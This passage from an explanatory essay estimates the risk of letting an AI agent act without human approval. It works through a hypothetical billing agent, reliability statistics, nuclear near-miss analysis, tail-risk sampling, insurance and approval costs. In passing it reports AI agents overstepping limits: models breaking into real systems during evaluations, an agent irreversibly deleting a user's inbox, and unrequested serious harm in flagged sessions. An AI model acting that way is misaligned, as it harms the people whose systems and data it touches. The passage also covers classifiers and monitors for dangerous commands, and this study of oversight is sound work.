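If the billing company requires 95% and has 90% prior confidence, each stage can be three times as long as the record. Its 4,000 clean tasks support 12,000 more. If those are clean too, the record is 16,000 tasks, which supports another 48,000. Each clean stage multiplies the record by four, so five would take it past 4 million tasks.

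At 4,000 tasks a month, the last of those stages would take 64 years. The company could go faster by giving the agent more work, but then it would also reach the end of each stage sooner. Bishop and colleagues calculate the effect of this kind of growth for vehicles. With a multiple of five, a fleet of constant size that has run safely for one year can run for five more. If the fleet grows at a steady rate, the same year of safe operation supports only about a year and a half. In another of their examples, a sudden fourfold increase in production cuts the supported period from 7.2 years to 4.5, and the period takes three years to recover.

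An organisation can add copies of an agent overnight, whereas a car fleet can grow only as fast as factories build cars. If the billing company took over the accounts of other firms and went from 4,000 tasks a month to 4,000 a day, it would use up its 12,000 supported tasks in three days. Deployment stages for agents therefore need a limit on the number of tasks, because a limit on the number of months would allow almost any amount of exposure.

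The main objection is that the early stages are still a gamble. Before the first task there is no record at all, so the company with 90% confidence accepts up to a 10% chance of losing its database, an expected cost of up to $500,000. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show that this is a general problem, even for systems with excellent safety claims. If p is the confidence in a claimed failure rate q, and the rate is at most Q if the claim is wrong, the chance of a failure on the next use is at most

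p × q + (1 − p) × Q

Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a system fails once in a billion uses, and believe that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses if they are wrong. The upper bound on the probability of failure per use is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse than their claim. Almost all of that bound comes from the 1% doubt, so halving the doubt would roughly halve the bound, while improving the claim to one in a trillion would barely change it.

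Deploying in stages doesn't reduce the total risk in this model either. The fault is present or absent from the start, and if it is present, continued operation will eventually trigger it. Stages are useful because they give people time to find the fault by other means and can limit the damage when the fault is triggered. A pilot with one self-driving car puts far fewer people at risk than a fleet of thousands. But the billing agent can lose the whole database on its first task, so giving it less work doesn't make the loss smaller. The company would also have to limit what the agent can reach, for example by starting it on a separate database with 1% of the accounts.

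The method also assumes that nothing important changes between stages. Bishop and colleagues would let a record carry over to a new version if the developer can show convincingly that the change doesn't make the system less safe. That is hard to show for a new language model, so the company could have to return to the first stage after a provider's update. And the method can't continue after a catastrophe, because a single lost database proves that the fault is there.

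### Why a longer clean run can lower confidence

All these calculations assume that tasks are independent. As the last section explained, an analyst who doubts this can become less confident as a clean run gets longer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports this effect in software testing, and Salako and Zhao (2024) explain why it happens in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

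The model describes the software by x, the overall chance that a test fails, and λ, the chance that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals x, the tests are independent, and the chance of n clean tests is (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, the software either passes every test or fails every test, so the chance of n clean tests is 1 − x, however large n is.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows the effect. An analyst wants to claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses and starts with three possibilities:

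- a 75% chance that the rate is 1 in 100,000 and the tests are independent;
- a 24% chance that the rate is 1 in 10,000 and the tests are independent;
- a 1% chance that the rate is 1 in 10,000 but the results never change.

Only the first possibility makes the claim true.

| Clean tests | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 50,000 | 97.5% |
| 300,000 | 79% |
| 500,000 | 34% |
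| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

At first the clean tests rule out the second possibility, and confidence rises. But a good system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 should fail about ten times in a million tests, and its chance of passing them all is only 1 in 22,000. A flaw in the tests is then a much more plausible explanation. The tests may all have been easy, the method of choosing them may have left out the cases that cause failures, or the check for failures may not work. For the billing agent, perhaps no customer has yet made a request that involves deleting records, or an automatic restore from backup has hidden a loss.

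Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can weaken the evidence from a clean record. In one of Salako and Zhao's calculations, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the analyst has no doubt that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the system fails fewer than 4.7 times in 100,000. A doubt of just 0.35% raises that bound to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. This bound assumes the worst prior, which an analyst could rule out with evidence that the tests were varied and the checks worked, but not with more clean tests of the same kind.

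The result is different if the system may have no fault. A system without a fault never fails, so the analyst should expect a long clean run from it. If the example assigned its 75% to a system without the fault, confidence would keep rising towards 98.7% as clean tests accumulated. It would not reach 100%, because clean results cannot show whether the system has no fault or the tests would pass even if it had one. For the billing company, evidence that the agent cannot delete the database is therefore more useful than evidence that it rarely would.

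A few failures can help. Salako and Zhao point out that one early failure, in a run that also contains successes, rules out the possibility that every test gives the same result. Confidence can then approach certainty, although it takes many more clean tests to make up for the failure. The billing company can't risk losing its real database to learn this, but it can delete a test copy and see whether its monitoring raises an alarm.

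## Estimating catastrophes that have not happened

The billing company can't tell from its clean record whether its agent would lose the database once in a million tasks or once in a hundred thousand. It can still estimate the risk from events that are easier to observe, such as failures of single safeguards, near misses and mistakes in tests. Each estimate relies on an assumption about how those events relate to losing the database.

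### Multiplying the steps that must all fail

Several things have to go wrong before the company loses its database. The agent has to issue a command that would wipe the billing tables, its permissions have to let the command through, and the backup has to fail. Suppose the agent issues such a command in 1 in 1,000 tasks, its permissions wrongly allow it 1 time in 100, and the backup fails 1 time in 100. Then

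P(loss) = 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million tasks

This is Bouke's formula with the second factor split in two. At 48,000 tasks a year, it gives a 0.5% chance of a loss each year and an expected cost of $2,000 a month. The chain doesn't include an approver, so the estimate is for the agent working alone.

The company could never observe a rate of 1 in 10 million, but it can check each step. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about four wrong deletions a month. If none of the six actions that the approvers rejected was a wrong deletion, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75 per 1,000, so the assumed rate is slightly cautious. For the permissions, the company can look up how long the agent has held rights it shouldn't have and compare that with the assumed 1% of the time, which is just under four days a year.

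The backup is harder to check. A company that has restored its database successfully once a month for a year has 12 successes, which put a 95% upper bound of 22% on the failure rate. It would need 299 successes in a row to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

Errors in the steps also compound. If the company trusts each of the three figures to within a factor of five, and the errors are independent, it can trust the product only to within a factor of 16. The product is the median of a lognormal distribution, and the mean is 2.7 times higher.

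### Failures with a common cause

The multiplication is correct only if each probability takes the earlier failures into account. The third factor has to be the chance that the backup fails when the permissions have already failed. That may be much higher than 1 in 100, because one careless change can cause both failures. For example, an engineer might give the agent an administrator account that can delete both the tables and the backups.

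If 10% of permission failures also disable the backup, the third factor becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

The chance of a loss is then about eleven times higher, at 1.09 per million tasks.

| Share of permission failures that also disable the backup | Chance of a loss per task | Chance of a loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10 million | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1 in 5 million | 1% |
| 10% | 1 in 920,000 | 5% |
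| 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 22% |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 38% |

With a share of 10%, cutting the backup's ordinary failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would lower the total risk by only 8%. Keeping the backups under a separate account that the agent can never use would remove most of that risk.

A chain also leaves out every route that nobody thought of. The agent might overwrite the tables with wrong values instead of deleting them, and the backup might copy the wrong values. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during evaluations after a misconfiguration left internet access open. Anyone who had built a chain assuming the tests were isolated would have put that risk at zero.

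### Near misses in nuclear power

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used near misses to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces the programme to a review group that recommended in 1978 that the NRC make more use of operating data. The NRC set up the programme the next summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

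The programme looks for precursors, which are events that could have led to damage to the reactor core if more had gone wrong. It has three steps:

1. Plants must report every failure of a safety function and every departure from their licence conditions. NRC staff screen the reports for possible precursors.
2. An analyst places the event in an event tree, a diagram of the ways an accident could unfold, with a probability at each branch. The analyst treats the failures that happened as certain and keeps the usual probabilities for everything else, including the chance that operators would have fixed the problem in time.
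3. The result is the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. For a fault that lasted some time, such as a broken pump, the analyst calculates how much it raised that probability.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* classifies a fault as a precursor if the resulting probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, an important precursor at 1 in 10,000, and a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. The NRC reported that a significant precursor identified in 2002 involved several simultaneous faults at the Davis-Besse plant.

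The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a typical year. Plants filed 165 reports, of which the staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24. Nine were precursors, and an inspection found a tenth that was not in the plants' reports. When South Texas 1 lost its outside power supply that July, for example, the chance of core damage was 4 in a million. One faulty emergency generator at the Susquehanna plant counted as a precursor for both of the plant's reactors, the kind of common cause that simply multiplying probabilities misses.

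The method can estimate an accident rate from a long list of harmless events. From about 19,400 reports for 1969 to 1979, analysts identified 169 precursors and estimated 2.3 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, they found more precursors per year (58 in total), which would have suggested that plants were becoming less safe if they had only counted them, but they estimated just 0.16 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years because the events were less dangerous.

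The billing company could score its own near misses in the same way. If the agent tries to wipe the tables and the permissions stop it, the chance that this attempt would have ended in a loss was 0.01 × 0.109, or about 0.1%. Suppose an audit then finds that the permissions were wrong for a whole month, although nothing happened. The agent would normally attempt about four wrong deletions in a month, with only the backup to prevent a loss, so the chance of losing the database that month was about 11%. That is about the same risk as a hundred blocked deletions, but a company that logs only what the agent attempts would miss it.

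Sattison says nuclear plants almost always comply with the reporting rules, because inspectors work permanently at each plant and the penalties are severe. AI agents have no equivalent system. Even in nuclear power, some events didn't fit the models. The 1990 report contained 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts didn't analyse because it was impractical or they lacked the information.

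The main objection to near-miss analysis is that minor and severe events may have different causes. Double charges may come from misread invoices, while a lost database would come from a wrong permission, so preventing double charges would not protect the database. If all six actions that the approvers rejected were wrong refunds, the company learns nothing from them about the risk to its database.

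The nuclear data partly support this objection. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so most precursors reveal little about the worst ones. But both were losses of outside power, one of the two most common triggers of precursors. The common events indicated the right kind of failure, but not how severe it could be. A near miss is therefore useful evidence about a catastrophe only if the company can trace the remaining steps from one to the other.

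### Testing the riskiest tasks

If the company knows which tasks are most dangerous, it can test those far more often than they occur and then correct for the difference. This is stratified sampling. Suppose requests to merge or close accounts make up 1% of traffic. The company runs 50,000 of them on a copy of its systems, and in five runs the agent destroys the copy and leaves no usable backup. The contribution to the overall rate is

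0.01 × 5/50,000 = 1 in a million tasks

Testing on ordinary traffic would take about 5 million runs to produce five such failures. The test copy needs the same permissions and backups as the live system, including their faults, or the tests will measure only the agent's part in the chain of events.

With only five failures, the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 2.3 per million. The estimate is also proportional to these requests' share of traffic, so it triples if they make up 3% of tasks instead of 1%.

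The larger problem is that the estimate of 1 in a million leaves out the other 99% of tasks, so it is a total only if nearly all the danger is in the chosen group. If the agent is more likely to wipe the tables during a routine currency update, the tests will miss it. Even if the company also ran 50,000 of the other tasks and none failed, the upper bound on their contribution would still be 59 per million, far more than the risk it measured.

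### Making the model fail more often

Importance sampling changes the model instead of the tasks. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a model by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. They draw k responses from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's chance of a harmful response as

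(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing it, and q(x) is the unsafe version's. If 20% of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those, the estimate is 1 in 10,000.

In tests, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing responses from the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

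They also showed that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that could produce harm. When they put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and took only its most likely response to each, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. With 10,000 responses to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful response. In another model, paraphrasing one request without changing its meaning raised the chance of a harmful response from about 1 in a million to 19%. An estimate based on one customer's wording of a billing request may therefore be badly wrong for another's.

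Importance sampling needs access to the model's internal parameters, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. The experiments also covered single responses from models that don't reason before answering, which is a simpler setting than an agent working through a long task.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events in stages, without access to the model's internals. They point out that deployment simulation loses precision when events are rare enough. They score the responses to a set of random prompts, keep the prompts with the worst responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and after four stages 30% of the prompts produce responses above the harm threshold, the probability that a random prompt does so is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000.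 They needed as few as 200 evaluations.

However, their prompts came from a mathematical procedure, not from users, so Eshra and colleagues describe the results as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment. They measured overlong and repetitive responses, which waste computing power but do little other harm.

Both methods deliberately produce many failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this can itself be dangerous when the failures are severe. The billing company can manage this danger by using a disposable copy of the database that is cut off from the real one.

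### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Another approach uses tests in which nothing has failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each test query comes to causing a failure. Their measure is the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. They then forecast how high p will be for the worst query in a much larger deployment:

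1. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to 1/n, the share that corresponds to the worst of n queries.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and in one of them this plot is straight.

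| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures, but the trend implies that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include a query with a 10% chance of causing a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, p was usually the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence.

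The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. This is an improvement for a company that wants to avoid false reassurance.

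In these tests, the small and large sets came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when queries in deployment are different. Angell and colleagues improved one part of the method by using their estimate for any harmful response in place of the estimate for a single harmful sentence. Their forecasts were accurate, but they extrapolated only a short way, from 30% of a set of paraphrases to the other 70%.

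Schwarzer and Niekum tested the original method on harder material, messages labeled toxic in the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

A forecast can be too low because the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, or because the test lacks a rare kind of input that deployment contains. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so a line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not predict the result in deployment.

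They address this by training the model until its worst cases become predictable. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, which used a small language model and a simple simulated world. The billing company can't retrain its provider's model, but it can include in its test set the rare kinds of task it knows about, such as year-end closing and bulk price changes.

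### Why past losses make the average look too low

The methods so far estimate how often a catastrophe happens, but the company also needs to know how much its agent's mistakes cost on average. Past losses are a poor guide to that average when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large losses make up most of the total.

Without approval, the agent would cause about six ordinary incidents a month, costing $1,200 in total. With the common cause included, losing the database has an expected cost of $21,800 a month, which brings the true average to $23,000. Recorded costs would match that average across many such companies, but any one company has a 77% chance of going five years without losing the database. Its accounts would then show an average of $1,200 a month, about a nineteenth of the true figure. If it lost the database once in those five years, its accounts would show about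 $84,500 a month, which is far too high.

The same happens when losses vary continuously. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The next table compares the Pareto distribution with the exponential distribution, which has a light tail.

| Distribution of losses | Share of the average due to the largest 1 in 100 | Share due to the largest 1 in 1,000 |
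|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 0.8% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | 3% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 66% | 53% |

With an α of 1.1, more than half of the average loss comes from losses so large that a company with a hundred past incidents has probably never had one. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite in theory and limited in practice only by how much the company has to lose.

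Reactor precursors have a similar pattern. Of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the two important ones accounted for about two-thirds of the measured risk.

### How insurers plan for losses without claims

Insurers often have to cover events that have never happened. They use catastrophe models, which start from a set of imagined events and estimate the frequency and cost of each. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues propose an insurance system for AI agents with eight parts, one of which is catastrophe modelling.

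Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, sets out a procedure. The insurer works through five layers:

1. **Exposure.** What the agent does, how many transactions it handles, and what it has permission to change.
2. **Controls.** Approval steps, limits on access, logs, and ways to undo an action.
3. **Events.** A library of possible losses, such as fraud by an agent or the failure of a supplier.
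4. **Severity.** The likely cost of each event, based on claims for similar losses in other lines, such as cyber and product liability.
5. **Dependencies.** The models, cloud services and other suppliers that many customers share.

Zhu argues that insurers can't wait for a full claims history, and points out that cyber insurers also relied on scenarios before they had one. The paper contains no loss estimates of its own, so it shows how to organise the judgements but doesn't test whether they are any good.

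Real cases can supply entries for the event library. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, irreversibly deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI lab. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, and Li thinks such thin records are one reason these risks are hard to price. Commercial modellers also offer ready-made sets of scenarios. CyberCube, for example, sorts AI losses into six families of events.

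The dependency layer matters most for catastrophes. Trout and colleagues warn that reliance on a few model providers could produce correlated losses. An insurer would then face a larger version of the problem that a company has when it runs several agents on one model. If 1,000 clients each have a 1% chance per year of a $5 million loss, and the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $50 million every year. If the losses all come from one faulty model update, it instead pays $5 billion in one year out of a hundred.

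Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, call this concentration the clearest new problem in insuring AI, because one failure in a model could hit many insurers at once. Such failures can also spread quickly across industries and countries and are hard to model with existing methods, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, described in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. In a precedent outside AI, an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

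Trout and colleagues describe a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast. Rosanes also reports the criticism that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind the study, sells AI insurance and so gains if people take the danger seriously. Trout and colleagues think ordinary policies won't be enough for the most extreme cases, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and suggest options like catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

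A single company can use the same approach on a small scale by asking people who know its systems. Suppose three engineers put the chance of losing the database within a year at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance is the average, 3.7%. If the loss would cost $5 million, the expected cost is $185,000 a year. The highest estimate accounts for 90% of that figure, so the company should spend its time finding out what that engineer knows. If the engineer is worried about a shared administrator account, the company can fix it and ask all three to estimate again.

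### What each method assumes and misses

| Method | What it assumes | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failure chain | The chain includes every important route, and each probability allows for the earlier failures | Routes that nobody listed and unsuspected common causes |
| Near misses | People record them, and a catastrophe would follow the same route | Severe failures with causes of their own, or with no warning |
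| Stratified sampling | Nearly all the danger is in the chosen tasks, and their share of traffic is known | Failures in any other task |
| Importance sampling | The unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original | Failures that the unsafe version rarely produces or the grader doesn't recognise |
| Extreme-value forecasting | The worst scores continue along a straight line, and future tasks resemble the test | Rare kinds of task that the test lacked, and new uses |
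| Scenarios and expert judgement | Experts can imagine the event and judge its frequency and cost | Events that nobody imagined |

For the billing agent, the failure chain with a 10% common cause gives 1.09 losses per million tasks, the targeted tests give 1 per million, and the engineers' average of 3.7% a year works out at about 0.8 per million. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the same few people probably drew up the chain, chose the tests and gave the estimates. A route to a loss that none of them thought of would be missing from all three. The company could ask an outsider who has seen none of this work to look for a way to destroy the test copy.

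## Turning the estimates into an autonomy level

The billing company now has estimates of how often its agent causes ordinary incidents with approval, how often it would cause them without, and how likely it is to lose the database. It can turn these into an autonomy level in five steps:

1. List the types of action the agent can take, and note which of them nobody can undo.
2. Estimate the ordinary and catastrophic harm from each type at each level of autonomy.
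3. Add the cost of review and compare the totals.
4. Reject any option whose chance of a catastrophe exceeds a fixed limit, however cheap the option is.
5. Decide in advance what evidence will give the agent more autonomy and what will take it away.

### Splitting expected loss into three factors

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from one decision as

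expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average cost of that harm. The first two factors closely match those in Bouke's formula, and the third converts the harm rate into money. If a faulty action causes harm if and only if it goes through, P(H | F, A) is the share of faulty actions that go through. A company can measure that share from its logs and lower it with approval steps, faster detection or a switch that halts the agent.

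Their worked example is an invented lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. Its model fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures cause harm, and the expected loss is $1,275 per application. Human review cuts the share to 15% and the loss to $225. Since review costs $100 per application and saves $1,050, the lender should pay for it.

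The same formula gives the billing company the opposite answer for ordinary harm. Its agent attempts 1.5 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks, and each costs $200 if it goes through. Approval lowers the middle factor from 1 to about 0.11 (0.167/1.5), which saves 27 cents a task. Approval therefore loses money if an approver costs 50 cents a task.

### Whether autonomy changes the failure rate

The decomposition assumes that P(F) is the same at every level of automation. Srivastava and Sah think this is plausible when one team builds and tests a model and another decides how to deploy it. But they point out that a company may test a highly automated system more thoroughly, and that such a system may handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases.

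Srivastava and Sah also give an example where the assumption may have failed. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software release, and its reliance on automation may have discouraged testing beforehand. But the case doesn't measure that effect. They calculate a 98% chance of failure by treating the $440 million as an expected loss, but one actual loss isn't enough to estimate how likely it was.

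Comparing a company's supervised and unsupervised logs would also partly compare easy tasks with hard ones, because people supervise agents less on hard tasks. In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. An incident can also do more harm without supervision if the agent adds to its first mistake.

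The billing company could test the assumption by running the same requests on a copy of its systems with and without an approver, but it would need about 24,000 tasks in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.5 to 2.67 harmful attempts per 1,000. It's easier to calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the decision, which requires the full comparison of costs.

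### Approval or no approval

The costs per 1,000 tasks, leaving out the database for now, are as follows.

| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Review at $0.50 a task | $500 | $0 |
| Ordinary harm at $200 an incident | $33 | $300 |
| Total | $533 | $300 |

Working without approval is $233 cheaper. Better approvers wouldn't make approval the cheaper option, because even perfect ones could prevent only $300 of harm and would still cost $500.

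The result does depend on the rate of harmful attempts, which is estimated from only six rejected actions. Those six are compatible with a rate of up to about 3.3 per 1,000. At that rate, incidents would cost $660 per 1,000 actions, and approval would be cheaper even without a catastrophe. The break-even rate is 2.67 per 1,000, 78% above the estimate. With a Jeffreys prior, and assuming the approvers caught every harmful attempt, there is about a 7% chance that the true rate is above break-even. The choice would also reverse if an unsupervised incident cost $355 instead of $200. A mistake would be affordable, however. Even at 3.3 per 1,000, letting the agent work without approval would waste about $500 a month, and the company could bring the approvers back.

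The database matters far more. If approval would prevent the $5 million loss, it is worth paying for when

catastrophe rate > $233 / $5,000,000 per 1,000 tasks

The break-even rate is about 1 in 21 million tasks. The company's record is too short to rule out a rate that high at 95% confidence, which would take 64 million tasks without a loss, or more than 1,300 years. The estimates from the failure chain, the targeted tests and the engineers are all around 1 in a million, roughly twenty times the break-even rate.

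This is a strong reason to protect the database but a weak reason to have a person approve every refund, because better safeguards could reduce the risk at much lower cost. The company could keep the backups under a separate account, which would remove the common cause of failure. It could also check the agent's permissions automatically every hour, which might cut the time the permissions are wrong from almost four days a year to about nine hours.

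| Safeguards | Chance of a loss per task | Chance per year | Expected cost of a loss per 1,000 tasks | Total without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.09 in a million | 5% | $5,450 | $5,750 |
| Separate account for backups | 1 in 10 million | 0.5% | $500 | $800 |
| Hourly permission checks as well | 1 in 100 million | 0.05% | $50 | $350 |

Working without approval is cheaper than working with approval only if both safeguards are in place. Approval costs $533, assuming that approvers would stop every command that could destroy the database.

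The company also needs a limit on the chance of a catastrophe, because a $5 million loss might close the business, which would do more harm than the $5 million figure reflects. If the limit is 0.1% a year, only the last row meets it, and the margin is small given that the company could trust the original chain only to within a factor of 16. The limit should apply to the whole year, so if the agent's workload triples, the permitted rate per task falls to a third.

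### Different permissions for different actions

So far the comparison has treated the agent's work as all of one kind. Suppose the month's tasks and rejected actions divide as follows.

| Action | Tasks | Rejected | Harmful attempts per 1,000, with 95% interval | Ordinary harm per 1,000 without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a charge | 2,400 | 1 | 0.4 (0.01 to 2.3) | $83 |
| Issue a refund | 1,200 | 2 | 1.7 (0.2 to 6.0) | $333 |
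| Update payment details | 400 | 3 | 7.5 (1.5 to 22) | $1,500 |

The break-even rate for each type is still 2.67 per 1,000. The whole interval for charge corrections lies below it, so the company can remove the approval step for those first. The evidence on refunds is too weak to show whether their rate is above or below break-even. Updates to payment details should keep their approval step, because the estimate is well above break-even and money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

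Requiring approval for everything costs $2,133 a month, and requiring it for nothing costs $1,200. If the estimates are right, requiring it only for payment details would cost about $813, less than either. Letting only charge corrections run without approval would cost about $1,050, which is reasonable until there is more evidence on refunds.

The agent should not have permission to delete or overwrite whole tables, because its job doesn't require it. When the job does require an irreversible action, such as closing an account, a person should approve each one. These actions are few, so reviewing them costs little. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public service appeared irreversible, though this figure relies on classifications by its own model, which had no information about what happened afterwards. If the same share of the billing agent's actions were irreversible,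 approving them would cost about $4 for every 1,000 actions the agent takes.

The company can release the remaining actions in stages, with a cap on the number of tasks in each stage, as in confidence bootstrapping. It should also restrict each charge correction to one account and save the old values, so that staff can reverse a bad batch.

### What approvers miss

A person who approves thousands of harmless actions may stop reading them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of this on its coding agent. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated classifier used in the product's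 "auto mode" blocked 89% of the same commands.

Data from real use suggests the same thing. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, so they may pay more attention to a few important questions than to many small ones. In sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people may use the two modes for different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

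Approval also takes time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* argues that review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. It reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. Business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes, although the busiest teams may have been the most likely to adopt it.

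Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but he notes that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026). He would rather limit what an agent can reach. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

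The testers' 13.6% catch rate for harmful actions probably doesn't apply to the billing company's approvers. If it did, their six rejections would imply that they let through about 38 wrong actions in the first month, and some customer would probably have complained. But they approved 99.85% of the actions they reviewed, so they could easily become careless.

An automated check may therefore be a good third option. If it caught 89% of the billing agent's harmful actions and cost a cent a task, the check and the remaining ordinary harm would together cost $43 per 1,000 tasks. The 89% may be optimistic, because wrong refunds are much harder to tell from correct ones than destructive commands are from safe ones.

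The check also shouldn't share the agent's weaknesses. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran two copies of one model in sequence on 6,000 retail and financial tasks. The second copy failed on 37% of all tasks, but on 92% of those where the first had failed. When the second model came from a different company, it still failed on 87% of the tasks where the first had failed. The first agent's errors may have caused some of the second's failures, but failures also overlapped strongly when the agents worked separately. The agents were doing tasks rather than checking each other's work, so these results suggest that automated reviewers may share an agent's weaknesses but don't measure how often they do.

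People who use agents a lot tend to move from approving actions to watching them. In Anthropic's February study, experienced users chose full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). Part of the increase in automatic approval may be people changing a default setting they disliked. Experience is also limited evidence of safety, since even 750 sessions without a serious incident show only that the rate of such incidents is below 4 per 1,000. Watching works only if a person can step in before the harm is done, which is often possible during a long coding session but not during a refund that takes a second.

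### One trust score or several conditions

Some systems reduce all the evidence about an agent to a single trust score, which can let good results on one measure offset a dangerous result on another. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon Web Services, calculates a score out of 100 in which safety has a weight of 20%. On that formula alone, an agent with zero for safety and perfect marks for everything else would score 80, which would put it in the "Trusted" tier, where it can execute and modify things. The design prevents this by also requiring a minimum safety score.

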